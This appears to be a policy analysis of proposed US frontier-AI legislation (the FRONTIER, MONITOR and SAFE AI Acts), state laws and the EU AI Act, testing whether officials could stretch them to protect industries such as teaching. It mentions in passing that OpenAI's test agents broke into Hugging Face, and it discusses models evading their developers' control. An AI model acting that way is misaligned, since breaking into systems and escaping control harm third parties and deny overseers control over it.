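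Greater presidential control also makes policy depend more on who won the last election. Stephenson (2008) argued in *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy* that a moderate amount of insulation can bring an agency closer to what most people want. Suppose the public wants safety rules with a strictness of 5 out of 10, presidents alternate between wanting 2 and 8, and the agency's officials always want 8. If either presidents or officials have full control, policy is always 3 points from the public's choice. If policy lands halfway between the president and the officials, it will be 5 under one president and 8 under the other, for an average gap of 1.5.

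After *Slaughter*, Congress has fewer ways to arrange that halfway position. The loss may be smaller than it looks, because commissioners were never very independent. Barkow found that many resigned when a president asked, and that recent presidents took only about 20 months to get a majority from their own party. Legal limits on the agency's powers still apply after the ruling, but enforcing them requires someone with a right to sue.

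### The next Congress

None of these devices can stop a later Congress from changing the statute. Congress could add job losses to the list of harms, lower a threshold or remove an expiry date, and a court would have to enforce the new version. Congress brought trucks under the ICC by amending the commission's statute.

The difficulty of passing laws helps a narrow statute stay narrow, but it also helps a bad one last. The same vetoes and Senate rules that would block the teachers' amendment would also block its repeal. Bagley (2010), in *Agency Hygiene*, replied to Barkow that Congress could redesign an agency after an industry had captured it, but might take a very long time to do so. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design*, found that agencies more insulated from the president tended to last longer, but Congress abolished the CAB and the ICC even though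 both were independent commissions.

The consumer finance bureau that Congress created in 2010 had some of the strongest protections available. Its director served a fixed term, and the Federal Reserve funded it without an annual vote in Congress. Barkow treated it as a test of good design. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could fire the director at will, and in 2025 Congress cut the bureau's maximum funding almost in half.

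## How the FRONTIER Act and the state laws would stand up to pressure

The FRONTIER Act would give threatened industries very little they could use to protect themselves, at least in the version that reached the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and it went first to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). That committee also handles health care and broadcasting, so doctors and media companies are already familiar with it. One of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since revised the bill, and tougher rival bills have appeared, but none had become law by December 4. The July text is detailed enough to test clause by clause. Most of the clauses hold up well, but nearly all of them depend on one definition.

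### The definition of catastrophic risk

The bill uses much the same threshold as the Great American AI Act: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, all from a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things. The first is giving people help they can't get from public sources with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. The second is acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

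The single-incident requirement alone rules out most complaints about AI in the professions. If AI therapy contributed to 60 suicides over two years, that would be a good reason for a law about AI therapy, but the suicides would be 60 separate incidents, just as a million badly drafted wills would be a million separate incidents. The bill also excludes information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

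"Property" includes intangible property but not the lost value of shares, and that exclusion matters. In May 2023 Chegg, a company that sells homework help, said it was losing potential customers to ChatGPT. Its shares lost almost half their value in a day, or about $1 billion. Without the exclusion, a lawyer for Chegg could at least have tried to call that a billion-dollar loss from a single incident. The lawyer would still have had to show that ChatGPT was doing something on the list, which doesn't include answering homework questions.

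Publishers have a slightly better argument than other threatened industries, because copyrights are intangible property and the definition includes theft. A newspaper group might claim that a model reproducing its archive without human oversight is stealing it. The claim would probably fail, since the Supreme Court held in *Dowling v. United States* (1985) that copyright infringement wasn't theft under the federal law on stolen goods.

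The bill defines emergencies more loosely. The government can block a model only over an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". But any model that poses a catastrophic risk today poses a present one, even if the disaster might be five years away, so read literally, "imminent" adds almost nothing. A court might still apply the word's ordinary meaning, but it would be safer to define an imminent risk as one likely to cause the harm within, say, 90 days.

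### Thresholds that can only go up

The bill places more requirements on larger developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations is a frontier developer and must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer is "large" if, over three years, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. Large developers must also publish a safety plan, pay for a yearly audit and register with the government. A "very large" developer, which has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI over the same period, must also hire an IVO to judge whether its safety measures are good enough.

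A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise these thresholds but not lower them. SB 1047's first draft, by contrast, let an agency move one of its thresholds in either direction. The start-up in the earlier example, with $100 million in revenue, would not face the heavier duties unless it had also spent $1 billion on AI. If OpenAI lobbied the Under Secretary to extend those duties to the start-up, the Under Secretary would have no power to do so.

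The law could still come to cover many more companies if the Under Secretary did nothing. Suppose that training a model with 10²⁶ operations costs $150 million now and that the cost halves every year. In five years it would cost less than $5 million, and hundreds of companies might be frontier developers. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds every two years and set them to cover developers whose work poses a catastrophic risk. But an official who liked having hundreds of companies to oversee could find reasons to delay raising the thresholds.

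A smaller doubt is whether fine-tuning another developer's frontier model counts as training one, since a model's computing total includes both the original training and any later fine-tuning. A start-up that spends $20,000 adapting such a model for algebra lessons probably hasn't trained a frontier model, because the bill refers to a developer that used the amount of computing power that defines one, and the start-up used hardly any. A sentence exempting companies that adapt other developers' models would remove the doubt.

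### Weighing benefits against danger

An IVO has to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Lost jobs don't count as catastrophic risk, so an IVO that followed the bill's text couldn't fail a developer for putting tutors out of work. But the bill doesn't define "benefits", so an IVO could interpret the word in a way that favors the leading developers or, if it read the bill less faithfully, the threatened industries.

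Suppose two very large developers have equally capable models. Thieves have a 1% chance of stealing either one and starting a pandemic that costs $1 trillion, so each model has an expected cost of $10 billion. The leader's model brings its many customers $40 billion in benefits, while its rival's brings $8 billion. The leader passes and the rival fails, although their models are equally dangerous. (If most of the danger came from customers instead of thieves, the leader's larger customer base would raise its risk too.)

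An IVO might also subtract other people's losses from the benefits. If it subtracted $32 billion in lost fees and wages from the leader's $40 billion, the leader would fail too. Congress could prevent both results by telling IVOs to ignore a developer's market share and the income that other businesses lose.

Dean Ball's plan offered developers protection from lawsuits in return for certification. The July bill makes assessment compulsory for very large developers and gives the legal protection to the IVO instead. After a catastrophe, people could sue the IVO only over a death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. This would encourage more organizations to become IVOs but give them less reason to be strict. The main pressure on them would come from the Under Secretary, who would have to revoke an IVO's license if models it had approved turned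 out to be unsafe, unless the IVO had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

### Emergency orders

Only the Secretary of Commerce could block a model under the July bill, by issuing an emergency order. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold one and decide. The Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. To block the model for longer, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at the time.

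An AI developer would therefore have a decision in about 40 days, far sooner than World Airways did. But except on constitutional grounds, no court could review a provisional order until a final one followed. The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a similar order under this bill could have ended before a judge reviewed it. A Secretary could shut down a company's model for up to 45 days, to punish the company or help its competitor, without defending the decision in court. This would be hard to repeat, because a second provisional order would need materially different facts.

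The commerce secretary, who signed the June letter, would hold the new power. The secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but wouldn't need their agreement. The technical staff therefore couldn't stop a political decision, but they could make it embarrassing, because Congress would receive every order within three days, along with any technical assessment.

In exchange, the bill would bar all federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model in any other way over an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue at once if one tried. The June case shows how an official might get around this. David Sacks defended that order as a response to a possible cyber weapon, which sounds like a catastrophic risk, but Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence, which a government lawyer could describe as ordinary espionage. The clause applies when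 an official acts "in substantial part" because of catastrophic risk, so a judge would have to decide which reason was the real one.

The clause doesn't affect other kinds of harm, so a federal agency could still restrict AI tutoring if an existing education or consumer law allowed it.

### Where officials would have discretion

The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, and the bill doesn't require Senate confirmation. Senators would therefore get no chance to ask a nominee, on the record, whether lost jobs count as a safety problem.

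Among other rules, the Under Secretary would define a "substantial modification", a change to how a developer offers a model that is significant enough to require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Adding a feature can qualify. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, review those requirements every year, and could update them. Companies and the public could comment on the rules, and courts could strike them down if they addressed something other than catastrophic risk. But a requirement that added expensive paperwork about real catastrophic risks would be much harder to challenge.

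The safety plans must also explain how a developer uses widely accepted industry practices. Those practices come largely from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so a smaller competitor might have to show that it works the way they do. The bill limits this problem by exempting any developer that has spent less than $1 billion in three years.

Control over IVO licenses gives the Under Secretary more influence. Every element of an applicant's plan must be adequate, so the Under Secretary could find many grounds for refusing a license. A very large developer that had no IVO once the duty took effect could owe up to $1 million a day. If the Under Secretary licensed only one IVO, that IVO would become the kind of chokepoint that Ball feared. The GAO would report every year on the number of IVOs and any barriers to entry, but it couldn't make the Under Secretary license another.

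The FRONTIER Act has no sunset clause, so the power to issue emergency orders would continue even though the orders themselves expire. Threatened industries would get no renewal vote at which to ask for a wider mandate, but nothing would force Congress to reconsider a regulator that had gone wrong.

The FRONTIER Act also lacks the whistleblower protection that a June draft included. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that an employee could still lose their job for reporting a safety incident through the bill's confidential channel. The government would then rely more on what developers chose to tell it.

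### A teachers' union tries to stop AI tutoring

Suppose a teachers' union wants to stop AI tutoring, and both the Secretary and the Under Secretary are eager to help. Its targets are the start-up that adapts a frontier model for algebra lessons and a tutoring mode in a leading developer's chatbot.

| What officials could try | What stops them in the July text | Amendment the union would need |
|---|---|---|
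| Lower the thresholds to cover the start-up | The Under Secretary can only raise them | Allow lower thresholds |
| Call the tutoring mode a "substantial modification" | It must raise a question of catastrophic risk, and the developer mainly has to publish a report | Require approval before release |
| Make safety plans cover effects on schools | The plans deal only with catastrophic risk | Add education to the plans |
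| Tell IVOs to check lesson quality | IVOs assess only how developers handle catastrophic risk | Widen what IVOs assess |
| Order one special assessment after another | No limit on their number, but an assessment can't stop tutoring | Let the Under Secretary act on the results |
| Ban tutoring by emergency order | Tutoring poses no imminent catastrophic risk | Add harm to schools or jobs to the definition |

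The emergency order is the most worrying of these, because the bill already lets the Secretary restrict a model "for particular purposes or uses". This power is useful because the Secretary could block a model's dangerous help with virology and leave everything else running. But it also means the union wouldn't need Congress to create a new enforcement power. If Congress added "serious disruption of education" to the definition, without the requirement of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the Secretary could ban a model from tutoring while hospitals and banks kept using it.

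The power to restrict particular uses also removes the main practical obstacle in Ball's scenario, which is the anger of a model's other customers. The power would still be worth keeping, along with a sentence stating that lost jobs, income or market share are never grounds for an order. A later Congress could delete that sentence, but it would have to do so openly.

Without an amendment, the union's best chance would probably be a state attorney general. Under the July bill, one who had signed up to receive incident reports could sue a developer for breaking the transparency rules, including by not following its own safety plan, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. An attorney general who wanted the union's support at the next election could search the plan for a computer security promise the developer had broken, then offer to settle if the developer removed the tutoring mode.

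This resembles Ball's story about the filing cabinet. The July bill protects developers more than SB 1047's first draft did, because it excuses reasonable, good-faith mistakes in their reports on new models. The US attorney general could also pause a state's case by suing over the same violation. A court could order the developer to follow the transparency rules, but not to stop tutoring. Even so, a developer that earned very little from algebra tutoring might prefer to settle.

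The union could also report safety incidents itself, since the bill lets any member of the public do so. The bill counts "loss of control" of a model as an incident but doesn't define the phrase. The union might claim that an AI tutor that ignored its instructions was out of control, and the Under Secretary could respond by ordering a special assessment of the developer. If each assessment cost $2 million and the Under Secretary ordered four a year, a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.16% of it on them. That would be a nuisance but wouldn't justify giving up a profitable product.

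A real union would probably lobby a state legislature rather than spend money trying to influence the federal regulator. The July bill would restrict state rules for developers only where those rules concern catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect minors and decide what public schools buy. A state could forbid its public schools from buying AI tutors, and Illinois could keep its ban on AI therapy.

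### Changes since July

The first public push to widen the bill came from one of its sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat. After OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, he wanted to add language about containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). This was a healthy amendment to propose because it responded to a real incident and addressed the danger the bill already targeted.

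Child safety is a more likely way for the mandate to spread. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government rather than by AI companies. The coalition's letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), also listed safety rules for children's chatbots as deserving attention, though not among its minimum demands. Such rules are popular, and some supporters of frontier regulation already want them. But a safety body that oversaw children's chatbots would have a far better excuse to examine AI tutoring than one that dealt only with weapons and cyberattacks.

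The coalition also asked Congress to let states go further than federal law. Preemption had been the main complaint about the June draft, the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Trahan conceded this point in the November revision of the FRONTIER Act, which would make federal law a floor and let states set stricter rules.

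That should reduce pressure from threatened industries to widen the federal mandate, since they would keep their state laws. But leading developers had wanted one set of federal rules, so they have less reason to support the revised bill. A state could also create its own frontier body with a much looser definition of harm, and a union could then lobby that body instead of the federal government.

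The revision would also create an Office of AI Security and allow corrective orders, which require a developer to fix a problem. Officials would probably use these more often than emergency orders. Corrective orders would be fairly safe from drift if officials had to identify a catastrophic risk in each one and if each expired after a set time. Without those limits, officials could use them as an easier way to restrict a single use of a model.

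Two other bills have since proposed a new federal AI regulator. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and the bill is now a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has introduced the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes these and the revised FRONTIER Act as the three serious frontier bills now before Congress. All three would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

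The MONITOR Act would be the most vulnerable of the three to pressure, because it would require the government's approval before a developer could release an advanced model. A regulator friendly to the teachers' union could delay approving the next model and hint that approval would come faster without the tutoring mode. It wouldn't have to argue that tutoring posed a catastrophic risk, and because it would have issued no order, a court would have nothing to review. This would be much harder to do if models were approved automatically after 60 days unless the regulator objected.

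Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill would give officials less control over a model's release than the MONITOR Act would, since developers would mainly have to take part in the tests. Its weakness is its definition of an AI incident, which includes serious erosion of healthy labor markets. The union could therefore ask the Energy Department to gather evidence that AI was putting teachers out of work, and officials would be following the statute if they agreed. That evidence alone couldn't stop AI tutoring, but the union could use it in its next campaign for a ban.

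All of these bills will have to start again if Congress doesn't pass them before its current session ends on January 3, 2027. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has already told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. The auditors could start work before Congress passes any law limiting what they examine.

### California, New York and Illinois

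The teachers' union would get quite different results under the other proposals and laws:

| Bill or law | What the union could use | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Very little without an amendment | Not passed, and since revised |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Corrective orders, if their grounds are loose | Not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | The power to block a model, if its grounds are loose | Discussion draft |
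| MONITOR Act | Delay, because a release needs approval | Introduced in the Senate |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Labor markets as a subject for testing | Introduced in 2025, not passed |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing without an amendment | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Perhaps the rules its new office writes | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Very little, since audits deal with catastrophic risk | Passed by the legislature in 2026 |
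| EU AI Act | Harm to "society as a whole" | Enforced against frontier developers since August 2026 |

California's SB 53 is the hardest of these laws for an official to stretch. Its definition of catastrophic risk is almost the same as the FRONTIER Act's and also excludes lost share value. From 2027, a state department will recommend each year whether to update the law's main definitions, but only the legislature can change them. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties.

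California's legislature is more vulnerable to pressure. One party has controlled both houses and the governor's office since 2011, so an amendment about jobs would face fewer obstacles there than in Washington. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and two bills to keep human operators in driverless trucks, but he leaves office in January, and his successor may be less willing to disappoint the unions.

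New York's RAISE Act gives officials more discretion by creating an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write rules to carry out the law. The department also regulates banks and insurers. These companies are mostly AI customers, so they have little reason to want frontier models blocked. Insurance agents might, because AI could do much of their work, and they already know the department well. They would still have to persuade it that using AI to sell insurance is connected to a risk of mass casualties.

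Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits, but an auditor who checks whether a developer kept its promises about catastrophic risk has no reason to examine tutoring. A profession that wants protection from AI can get more from its own statute, as the state's therapists did.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have displaced much of this. Rep. Trahan's office listed all three state laws as examples of what the bill's preemption clause targeted, although the clause refers only to "new substantive obligations", which could be read to leave existing duties in place. Under the November revision, the state laws would survive wherever they were stricter. A developer might then answer to officials in Washington, Sacramento, Albany and Springfield, and a threatened industry would need only one of them to be sympathetic.

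### The EU's broader definition

European law gives officials more to interpret. CSIS found that governments still disagree about key definitions and scope, and the EU's concept of "systemic risk" is much broader than the American concept of catastrophic risk. Systemic risk covers risks specific to the most advanced models that have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models are widely used or because they could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

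A European teachers' union could make a reasonable argument under this definition. If millions of pupils used the same chatbot and learned less, the harm would be widespread and affect society as a whole. The union would have more trouble showing that the risk was specific to the most advanced models, because older chatbots can also do homework.

The AI Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can raise or lower that number unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based partly on how many businesses and other users the model has. The American Under Secretary could not change the American threshold or designate a model below it.

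So far the EU's code of practice has kept the AI Office focused on a much shorter list of dangers. A union could also turn to other regulators. The AI Act treats systems that grade students or decide school admissions as high-risk, under separate rules that take effect in December 2027. National authorities will mostly enforce those rules, which cover areas such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. They could make an AI tutor that grades its pupils more expensive to sell, but they don't let officials reject it for taking work from teachers.
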